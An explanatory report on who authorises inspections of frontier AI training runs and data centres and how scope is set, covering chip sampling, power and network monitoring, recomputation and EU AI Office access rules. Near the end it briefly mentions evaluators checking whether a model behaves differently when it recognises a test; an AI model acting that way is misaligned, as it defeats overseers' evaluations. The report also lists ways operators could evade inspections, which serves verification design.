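# Who authorises inspections of frontier AI training runs and data centres, and how their scope is set

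## What is inspected, and what an authorisation must settle

In an inspection of frontier AI, an outside body examines a place where a company builds or runs a powerful model, or the machines, the records or the model itself, to answer a stated question. The authorisation is the formal approval that permits the inspection and sets its scope, meaning which places, machines and records it covers, over what period, and what question it must answer. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current general-purpose models; in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include models no more than a year behind the best. They also describe standards for outside assessment of AI companies as nascent, so most of the arrangements discussed below are new, partial or not yet in practice.

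### Why the largest training runs happen in few places

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, a computer runs it on an example, measures how far the output was from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this with the next example. A training run is the whole of this computation, and it often lasts weeks or months. Anyone who copies the final weights has the model without having paid for the training run.

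Engineers measure compute, the amount of processing, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade, or about fourfold growth each year.

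No single chip could do this in a useful time, so operators network many thousands of them into a cluster that works on one job. Usually each chip handles a share of the examples, and the chips must pool their corrections before any can take the next step, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that regards powerful AI as a likely cause of human extinction, lists this need for fast connections among the features that make large training runs stand out, in the *Summary* of its research on verification. Fast connections are easiest to build inside one building or campus, and that is where the biggest runs take place.

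A large share of the world's AI compute is in a small number of data centres. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI counted just over 60 very large AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026. Together they have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, an Nvidia chip the industry uses as a yardstick, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* puts the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. Epoch also estimates that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Such sites are hard to hide. The International Energy Agency uses satellites to track 93 of them as they are built or expanded,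 according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

An inspectorate could therefore cover the biggest clusters by visiting a few sites, most of them in one country. But those clusters hold only 27% of the world's AI compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of the growing success of decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run over many smaller clusters, and MIRI points out that watching only the large sites gives a developer who wants to cheat a reason to do this. Compute is concentrated because of current engineering, and that may change. Even now, an authorisation that names only one building could miss part of a run.

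### The site, the workload and the model

If an agreement limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model, an inspector can check a company's compliance by examining the data centre and its chips, what the chips are running, or the finished model and its training records. Each of these contains different confidential information.

The site is the simplest thing to inspect. Wasil and colleagues describe inspectors who catalogue the identifiers of the chips in a data centre and compare them with the inventory that the operator declared. If the operator declared 50,000 chips and the inspectors find 80,000, they learn that the site has more computing capacity than declared, without seeing any code. But they also see how the operator arranges its chips, network, power and cooling, which is commercially valuable information. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing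 information about the hardware and software platform behind the company's AI supercomputing centres. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case as an example of how a rival might acquire the knowledge to build a similar model.

Counting chips reveals little about how they are used. Most chips that can run a finished model for its users (called inference) can also train a new one, so a cluster's workload, meaning what it is running at a given time, might be serving customers one week and training the next. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared clusters, so an operator who claims to be doing only inference would have to allow that claim to be checked.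 Logs of what the chips did may reveal code, weights and training data, so MIRI prefers verification methods that keep all of these hidden. In a data centre that rents out its machines, some of this information belongs to customers who are not under suspicion.

Visiting the data centre cannot show an inspector some things, such as whether the developer tested a partly trained model for its ability to help with biological weapons before continuing the run. For that, the inspector needs the model's records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what records of a run could establish: how much compute and data it used, how many parameters (weights) the model has, and which tests the developer ran, at what points, and with what results. Wasil and colleagues treat much of this as part of a separate inspection of the developer, which also includes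 code review and staff interviews. That inspection may take place in an office far from the data centre.

The risk of exposure is greatest when inspectors can read a model's internals or learn about its training data and methods. Hurel and colleagues rate the first as a high risk for theft of the model and the second as a high risk for its reconstruction. They note that in 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Their ratings are indicative and concern evaluators whom companies invite in, not government inspectors, but a copied model is no safer with a government.

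Arms control is only a partial guide to choosing among the three objects. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) observe in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding sarin is therefore often enough to establish a violation, while finding chips is not. So an authorisation has to specify which object it covers, and permission to count chips should not extend to reading logs, still less to copying weights. These limits can be as specific as where a camera points. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors' cameras in a data centre should point mainly at the chips, because their purpose is to show that nobody adds, removes or alters them.

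### Inspections, audits and evaluations

Writers on AI use these words loosely, and some use "audit" for all of them. The differences matter for an authorisation because each activity needs a different kind of access.

An evaluation tests a model by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and scoring the results. A basic test may need only a connection for sending questions and reading answers. An audit checks an organisation's conduct against a standard. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* discusses a typical case, in which an outsider assesses whether a company has complied with its own published policy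 for managing dangerous capabilities. This requires access to the company's documents and people.

An inspection starts from a factual question, and the inspector goes wherever the answer can be found, which may include the machine hall. It can borrow from the other two; an inspector who doubts a developer's test results might bring in an evaluator to repeat the tests. An inspection doesn't always involve travel, and the useful distinction is who chooses the evidence. Financial supervisors, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, call an inspection "onsite" when their staff actively gather private information from a firm, even remotely, and "offsite" when they review public information and reports the firm has submitted.

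### How inspectors get in, and what sends them

Access can rest on consent, on a regulator's decision or on a court order.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Under it, each company should have an independent external auditor assess whether its internal controls work. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the document creates no legal duty or penalty and names no agency to supervise compliance. The companies choose their auditors, which Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts as a merit because it avoids government licensing. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company for breaking a public promise. However, Cato objects that the accord leaves unclear when, and on what grounds, the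 government may step in.

Consent is quick and avoids a lawsuit, but whoever gives it can also set terms. Brundage and colleagues write that access to non-public information is now usually granted through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

A regulator with a statutory power to demand access does not have to negotiate, and a company that refuses may face a penalty. The notes to the draft treaty on superintelligence mention a strict version from another industry, in which American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service are on site. Where the law requires a court order, the agency must first persuade a judge. For regulatory inspections, the order can be an administrative warrant, which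 requires a lower standard of justification than a criminal search warrant. Treaties mix these forms, because a state consents once, when it joins, but still needs some power in its own law to get foreign inspectors into a private company.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues worked from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They propose three triggers for on-site inspections under a future AI treaty: a routine schedule for the most important facilities, an anomaly in monitoring data, and a request from a member state. In practice, such a request often amounts to an accusation.

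Routine visits imply no suspicion, so they give little offence, but they leave gaps in coverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An anomaly, such as a jump in a site's power consumption or an unexplained flow of chips into a region, can prompt an inspection somewhere that was not due for a routine visit that month.

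Formal challenge inspections are short-notice visits to a site where somebody suspects a breach. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say these inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspect. They therefore propose that certain compute anomalies trigger an inspection automatically, without a state having to make an accusation. They list no cases of the historical pattern, so it is hard to tell how strong it is. Somebody would also still have to choose the threshold, which is a political decision, and a data centre's power use can jump for innocent reasons.

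### Four questions for every case

Legal forms differ too much to compare clause by clause, but four questions apply to all of them: who approves the inspection, what the approval must specify, who inspects, and how the inspected party can object.

It is hard to specify what an inspection should check. A question such as "Is this company developing AI safely?" is too vague for an inspector to know what to look for. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how such goals can become concrete, checkable claims. For example, an inspector could check whether the cluster at a given address ran a training job of more than 10²⁶ operations between 1 March and 31 May. This specifies a place, a period and a fact, and implies which records matter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests even narrower inspections, in which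 inspectors visit only the largest clusters and open randomly chosen racks, only to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

A tight scope protects secrets, but a company that knows the exact scope beforehand can hide things outside it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. An authorisation may therefore have to specify in advance how its scope can be expanded and who must agree.

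The inspectors could be a regulator's own staff, officers of a rival state, an international body or a private firm. Of the bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, 95% have the two states inspect each other. Only 4.9% of the bilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors, compared with 47.4% of the multilateral ones. Multilateral treaties use institutions more often partly because hundreds of mutual inspections are very hard to coordinate, and partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politics.

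An inspected party may want to object before, during or after an inspection. Before entry, it can contest the approval. During the inspection, it can ask for managed access, rules that let it shield unrelated secrets while the inspectors still get their answer. Wasil and colleagues imagine inspectors who can establish that no unauthorised training run is under way without learning what tasks the cluster is performing. Afterwards, the party can dispute the findings. Brundage and colleagues favour giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. The party can also hold the inspectors to minimisation, the rules on what they may copy, keep and pass on.

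Who approves an inspection affects everything else the authorisation settles. An inspectorate that signs its own authorisations decides how much it needs to see, and it has reason to ask for more because it will be blamed for anything it misses. A company that approves its own inspection will tend to prefer a convenient date and a narrow question. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping around for a favourable auditor, and the same worry applies to approvers if either side gets to pick one. Independent inspectors do not solve this, because even an honest inspector will find nothing if the question is too narrow. An approver who belongs to neither side makes the inspectors write down their question and their grounds before they enter, and gives outsiders some reason to trust the result, whatever it is.

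That takes time, because the approver has to read the request and probably needs technical help to understand it. Meanwhile, the operator can stop a job or move it elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs and concealed hardware among the likely ways of evading a data-centre inspection. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The rules also become outdated faster than in older fields. The chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

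An approver could order the operator to preserve its logs at once and rule on access later. Alternatively, it could approve a trigger in advance, so that a defined anomaly lets inspectors in without a new decision. An advance trigger is much faster, but the independent approver then reviews the general rule instead of each visit, and an operator who thinks the alarm was false has little chance to object until the inspectors are already inside.

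## What inspectors can check in a data centre and a training run

Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a cluster whether it is training a model or serving users, because the same chips can do both. They therefore have to compare what they can measure with what the operator has declared. They can count the chips, measure electricity and network traffic, read the records of a training run, or repeat part of the run and check whether the result matches. The simplest of these checks are possible today, but those that would reveal most about a run are still at the research stage.

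*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early system that combined several of them, and later designs borrow a good deal from it. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's laboratory DeepMind trained in 2022.) The system was meant to let governments confirm, without reading anyone's models or data, that nobody had used a large stock of specialised chips for a forbidden training run.

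In this system, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, would pause the chip at random moments and copy whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would record only a hash, a short code calculated from the copied file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file, but the hash alone doesn't help to reconstruct it. The developer would also keep a training transcript containing the training data in the order the model received them, the settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved partway through the run.

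Inspectors would pick chips at random from a directory of chip owners. They would read each chip's serial number to confirm that it was the one they had requested and that the owner had not resold it. They would also collect the stored hashes and check the chip for physical tampering. The developer would then have to produce a transcript accounting for each hash. An operator who did not want inspectors on site could remove the sampled chips' storage and send the chips to a neutral site.

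Shavit presented this as a design with open problems. An important one is that chips do not yet keep such logs. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by 2023, many without the security features his plan needs. Three years later, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classifies meters built into chips as requiring research and development. It cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

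Several newer designs therefore add instruments outside the chip, which operators can fit to hardware they already own. Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe two sets of these instruments in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and distinguish two things that inspectors need to know about a cluster: whether the declared jobs were what the operator claimed, and whether the cluster ran anything else. A check may settle only one of these.

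### Counting chips and sampling them

A count of chips puts a ceiling on how much computing a site can have done. Suppose inspectors confirm that a hall contains 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume a utilisation of 40%, meaning that they achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds. The hall's output over that time is

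10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators have so far had to rely on developers' own reports of training compute. According to Ansari, neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical check on those reports.

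The same calculation can show that a site did not complete a given run. This hall could not have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP between 1 March and 31 May, because even at full speed for all 92 days its chips could manage only about 8 × 10²⁵. This assumes that the speed used in the calculation is right for the kind of arithmetic the run used. The hall could still have contributed to a larger run spread over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than buildings partly for this reason.

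Inspectors can use a chip count to calculate the most computation a data centre could have done, but they can learn much less from it about how much it actually did, or for what purpose. Baker and colleagues put utilisation at anywhere from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well the engineers have done their work. Over 30 days, the 10,000 chips might therefore have performed anywhere from 2.6 × 10²³ to 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and they might have been answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

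Inspectors can read every serial number in a hall, but examining a chip for alterations takes longer, so they would examine a random sample. If a share *p* of the chips has been altered, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

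With 1% of the chips altered, 300 samples give a 95% chance. With 0.1% altered, the same 300 give only 26%, and inspectors need about 3,000 to get back to 95%. A handy rule is to divide three by the share one wants to detect. (The formula slightly overstates the work at a small site. If 10 chips in a hall of 10,000 have been altered, about 2,600 samples are enough, since inspectors do not examine the same chip twice.)

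The share of altered chips that inspectors need to be able to detect depends on the rule they are checking. One per cent of the hall is 100 chips, which can perform about 10²³ operations in a month, a hundredth of the EU figure. If a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP had to use altered chips and finish within a year, it would need roughly 800 of them, or 8% of the hall. A sample of fewer than 40 chips would then have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, so an authorisation that required 3,000 examinations to enforce that rule at that site would be hard to justify. If the operator had a hundred such halls, 800 chips would be less than 0.1% of the total, and the larger sample would make sense.

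Shavit reached a similar result with a formula that also accounts for how often chips log their activity. He calculated that if an owner had 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 770 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run about thirteen times larger, they would need only 60. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, anywhere among 10 million chips worldwide would take 2.4 million samples a year. Sampling therefore works well against the largest runs but becomes impractical for small ones.

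These figures assume that an examination always exposes an altered chip and that the inspectors draw the sample themselves from a complete list. If an examination exposes an altered chip only half the time, sampling 300 chips when 1% are altered gives a 78% chance of finding one, instead of 95%. A clean sample never proves that every chip is sound. After 300 clean examinations, an inspector can report that alterations to 1% or more of the chips would probably have been found, and whoever authorises the inspection should ask for a finding in that form.

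### Power and network readings

Inspectors can use a cluster's power draw to tell whether it is training a model or answering users. In each step of a training run, the chips calculate and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange. This happens about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls at regular intervals. When chips are answering users, their power draw doesn't rise and fall together, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

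*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the beat of training in a data centre's power draw as it speeds up and slows down. The paper tests the detector on simulated five-minute recordings from a meter at the building's supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector recognised at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm on 1% of recordings from a site that mainly served users. The meter has to take only two readings a second, and inspectors need not trust the operator's software because the meter sits outside the operator's equipment.

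A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a site that had done nothing wrong would set off about three alarms a day. An authorisation that let inspectors in after any alarm would in effect permit constant visits. Kimpson and colleagues get much better results by judging a whole day of readings together. Even when the operator tried hard to conceal the run, they caught at least 87% of runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases.

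Ansari had noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so these numbers fill a gap. But they come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has yet confirmed them with measurements from a real one. The detector responds to a rhythm in power use, so other jobs with a similar rhythm can also set it off. Inspectors also cannot identify the model or its training data from a power reading. Instruments closer to the chips reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which a fast sensor clamped around a chip's supply cables distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. But inspectors would need access to individual servers to use such a sensor.

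Meters can also help with what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors work out how much computing the cluster did in total, subtract what the declared jobs would have needed, and ask about the remainder. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator declares one training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that run should have taken about 3.5 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the meters show that all the chips were busy all month, 3.7 million chip-hours are unexplained, enough for a second run of the same size.

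Badly written software looks much like an undeclared job, though. At 20% utilisation, the declared run would have used 6.9 million chip-hours and left almost none over. Baker and colleagues recognise that honest operators may fail such a test, and they suggest that inspectors estimate the utilisation achievable in practice and even help the operator reach it. They also say inspectors could estimate the number of operations from the power the chips drew, or compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Each method has sizeable error margins, so compute accounting is better at finding a large undeclared run than a small one.

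Network traffic is a richer source, but there is much more of it to record. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap inside a cluster could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so taps would have to record random samples or process the data as it passes. In principle, the samples could show whether the chips were exchanging the data the declared job required. Nobody has yet worked out how to reliably reconstruct a whole job from such samples, and tapping every link between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced hardware.

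In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a more modest project, which is to place taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and calculate hashes of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor could later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator could not substitute other data, because its hash would not match. The idea is still at an early stage, and the researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

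Inspectors can also check how a data centre's chips are connected, without recording any network traffic. Training needs fast links between chips, but a chip that produces text for users can do without them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. The inspector only has to confirm that the limit is in place, which doesn't require seeing any code. This method suits a site that has declared that it does no training, but is of little use where training is allowed.

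### Training records and recomputation

Cloud companies already keep billing records that show which chips a customer used, how many, for how long, and how the network connected them. Ansari classes these records as usable now. He also reports that software trained on cluster measurements such as power and network use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has tested it systematically on operators trying to disguise their activity. However, each provider's billing records cover only its own services, and when a developer owns its data centre, inspectors have no outside provider to ask.

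A developer's complete transcript of a training run would show the compute used and the tests run, and would let an inspector search the training data for prohibited material. But because the developer writes the transcript, reading it only tells the inspector what the developer claims. Recomputation is one way to test those claims.

Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit adapts a method other researchers devised for proving who trained a model. The inspector first checks that the run began from random weights, then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, a computer loads the earlier checkpoint and trains it on the recorded data, in the recorded order, for the recorded number of steps. The result should be very close to the later checkpoint but not identical, because tiny variations in the hardware make two runs diverge even when nobody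 cheats. The parties therefore have to agree in advance how large a difference they will accept.

If checkpoints divide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP into 1,000 equal segments, recomputing ten of them takes 1% of the original compute, or 10²³ FLOP, which is a month's work for 100 chips. The sampling formula gives a 94% chance that ten random segments include at least one false one if a quarter of all the segments are false, but a chance of under 10% if only 1% are.

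Baker and colleagues therefore combine recomputation with other tests, some of which take little enough computation to run on the whole record. For example, a model tends to memorise the data it was trained on most recently, so inspectors can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the transcript places just before it. Such tests also help show that the developer actually took the recorded steps, whereas a successful recomputation shows only that those steps lead to the recorded result. Shavit could offer no proven method for confirming this in 2023, and the tests in the 2025 design are still rules of thumb with limited experimental support. They also work poorly for some kinds of training. In certain forms of reinforcement learning, the model generates training data as it goes, so nobody can fix the order of the data beforehand.

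Even a perfect match would cover only the job the developer declared. To learn whether the cluster ran anything else, inspectors still have to check the chip count and the compute accounts.

### Getting an answer without taking the model away

Recomputation requires the weights, data and code, which a company least wants outsiders to have. Most designs address this by running the check on a computer that has access to all three but gives inspectors only the result.

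Shavit calls that computer a trusted cluster. It has no outside connection, and both sides are satisfied that it is sound. The developer first gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript, then loads the transcript into the cluster. The cluster checks that the hashes match, recomputes the chosen segments, applies the agreed rule, and reports whether the run passed.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes installing simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and building one separate data centre, verified jointly by the parties, where private calculations could take place. Baker and colleagues explain how rivals might share such a data centre. The inspecting side would supply and guard the chips so that it could trust the results, while the inspected side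 would control everything that leaves, including what people carry out.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft published online in 2026, proposes a system that would keep confidential data at the inspected site and forbid even encrypted copies from leaving. Taps record what the machines send and receive, the operator stores the recordings, and the inspectors get only signed hashes of them. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching recordings into a sealed computer, which produces an answer in a format that both sides approved beforehand.

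Some inspection questions, such as whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, need only a yes or no. One such answer reveals very little, but several can reveal more. By halving the range each time, an inspector could use twenty yes-or-no questions to pick out one number from a million, such as the approximate size of a model when the company has kept that size secret. An authorisation should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

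A bare "no match" gives the operator nothing to dispute and the inspectors nothing to follow up. The cause may be a violation, a software fault or a stray error in a memory chip. Baker and colleagues would allow a fixed amount of information beyond a single yes or no, such as which part of a declaration needs another look. The 2026 draft proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either error or bad faith. Without those steps, inspectors would have to either ignore mismatches or treat every glitch as cheating.

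### Whether inspection endangers the weights

Inspection may cause the theft that companies and governments fear. It brings outsiders into the building and attaches their devices to its most valuable machines. It also requires the operator to keep records that it might otherwise delete, including checkpoints that can take up terabytes each, and these could be stolen too. The worry is greater between rival states, because the inspecting government may have one of the world's best hacking agencies. Harack and colleagues call the tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. Baker and colleagues accept that, without strong precautions, a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

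Some checks don't require access to a model's weights. Inspectors can count chips or read a meter on the building's electricity supply to learn what hardware the operator has and how busy it is. This information is commercially sensitive, as the prosecution described in the previous section shows, but nobody can use it to rebuild a model.

Where devices must go inside, Baker and colleagues would have all parties use the same simple, published design, let the operator take apart a random sample, and physically restrict what the devices can transmit. People pose a similar risk, and escorts from the inspected side have accompanied nuclear arms inspectors for decades. Such escorts are part of what the chemical weapons treaty calls managed access. The 2026 draft sensibly proposes that, overall, the site should be no less secure with the monitoring system than without it.

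Those precautions address the objection well for chip counts and building meters, but only in theory for recomputation, because nobody has built a trusted cluster and shown that it can withstand a determined state. The closest technology in use is confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that runs an agreed program on data that neither party can read and signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break current versions, and cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such security features from Intel and AMD.

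The risk is therefore a good argument against only some inspections. An approver can ask whether inspectors could answer the same question with a less revealing check, and refuse access to the weights if a chip count would be enough.

### Turning a check into a line of scope

For each check, an authorisation has to set how much inspectors may examine, over what period, which data they may read and what they may take away. The table uses illustrative numbers to give an example for the hall of 10,000 chips, where inspectors are checking whether the operator completed an undeclared training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP between 1 March and 31 May.

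| Check | Sample and period | Data fields | Permitted output | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | All serial numbers; 300 chips, drawn by the inspectors, for closer examination; one visit | Serial number, chip type, position, signs of tampering | Total, mismatches with the declared list, number of altered chips | Now |
| Building power meter | Two readings a second, 1 March to 31 May | Time and power | One result per day: alarm or no alarm | Rough monitoring now; recognising training is research |
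| Job and billing records | Every job on more than 500 chips, 1 March to 31 May | Start, end, number and type of chips; no customer names, prompts or code | Chip-hours declared and chip-hours unexplained | Now, where a cloud provider keeps them |
| Network taps at the edge | All traffic hashed from installation onwards; 50 random challenges | Time and hash; contents only inside the sealed computer | Pass or fail for each challenge | Research |
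| Recomputation | Ten segments of each declared run, drawn by the inspectors | Checkpoints, data and settings, only inside the trusted cluster | Match or no match for each segment | Research |

Some limits on what inspectors can check depend on decisions made long before the inspection. A meter cannot measure activity from before it was installed, and a network tap cannot hash traffic that has already passed. Inspectors also cannot recompute a segment of a training run after the developer has deleted its checkpoints. A law or treaty meant to allow these checks therefore has to require meters and record-keeping before any suspicion arises. The authorisation for a particular inspection can then give access to only the part of the records that the inspection needs.

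The limit on job records can be too tight. Leaving out jobs on 500 chips or fewer spares small customers, but several such jobs could belong to one large run. If inspectors cannot account for many chip-hours, they will want to see the smaller jobs too, and the authorisation should state in advance whether they may.

Scher and Thiergart think that governments could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they were allowed in, but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not yet verify an agreement regulating what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Staff interviews and protected whistleblower channels would need much less preparation, although Baker and colleagues are unsure how reliable they would be against an organisation that confined its secret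 to a small group.

Researchers are still developing the other methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights or the machines. Scher and Thiergart point out that closer physical access can often substitute for such methods until they are ready. Inspectors who cannot yet get a yes-or-no answer without seeing the underlying data may have to read logs and code on site, under supervision. The operator then has to rely much more on the written limits of the authorisation to protect its secrets.

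## How the European Commission gains access to models and premises

In the European Union, the body that carries out an inspection usually also sets its limits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission decides when to examine a model, and a company that objects has to go to court afterwards. The Commission has investigated cartels in much the same way for decades, and the resulting judgments give a good idea of how firmly courts hold it to the scope it has set.

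The European Commission's powers over AI companies took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), and come with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The title slightly overstates the power to inspect models, which is a power to test them. The rules on models do not let officials enter data centres. A separate power, which the EU added in July 2026, does allow entry, but it concerns the products built on models.

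### From documents to the model

The Commission starts by requesting documents under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) for the technical documentation the Act already requires and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

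The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, gives two grounds for this. The AI Office may check whether a provider complies if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. It can start a systemic-risk investigation without first requesting documents or suspecting that anyone has broken a rule.

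Two other bodies are involved, but neither can prevent an evaluation. The AI Office must consult the European AI Board, which includes a representative from every member state, but it does not need the Board's consent. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk. The AI Office may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after such an alert, so it can also act without one.

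A request for access to the model must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline for giving access, and the fines for refusing. The AI Office may first ask the provider about its internal tests and safeguards, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The later request can then be narrower, because officials already know what exists, and it will rarely surprise the provider.

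### What an access decision can cover

Article 92 mentions access through an API, a connection that lets software send a model questions and receive its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools and components involved, and the conditions, including a time limit. It may also set a minimum speed, so that a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

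The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but it may extend to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It may include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to read and change the system's internal state while evaluators interact with it. The provider must also remove any constraint that would materially impede the evaluation.

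How much access is appropriate depends on what the AI Office wants to find out. To check whether the public version of a model will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can send test questions through an API. To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, evaluators may have to look inside the model as it runs. They could do that on the provider's machines, so even this would not obviously justify taking a copy of the weights.

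The regulation does not rank these forms of access by how much they reveal, or require the Commission to explain why a less revealing one would not be enough. A provider that objected would have to rely on the word "appropriate" and on the general principle of EU law that a measure must not go further than its purpose requires. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary, must protect them, and must delete them when they no longer need them. The same duties apply to outside experts.

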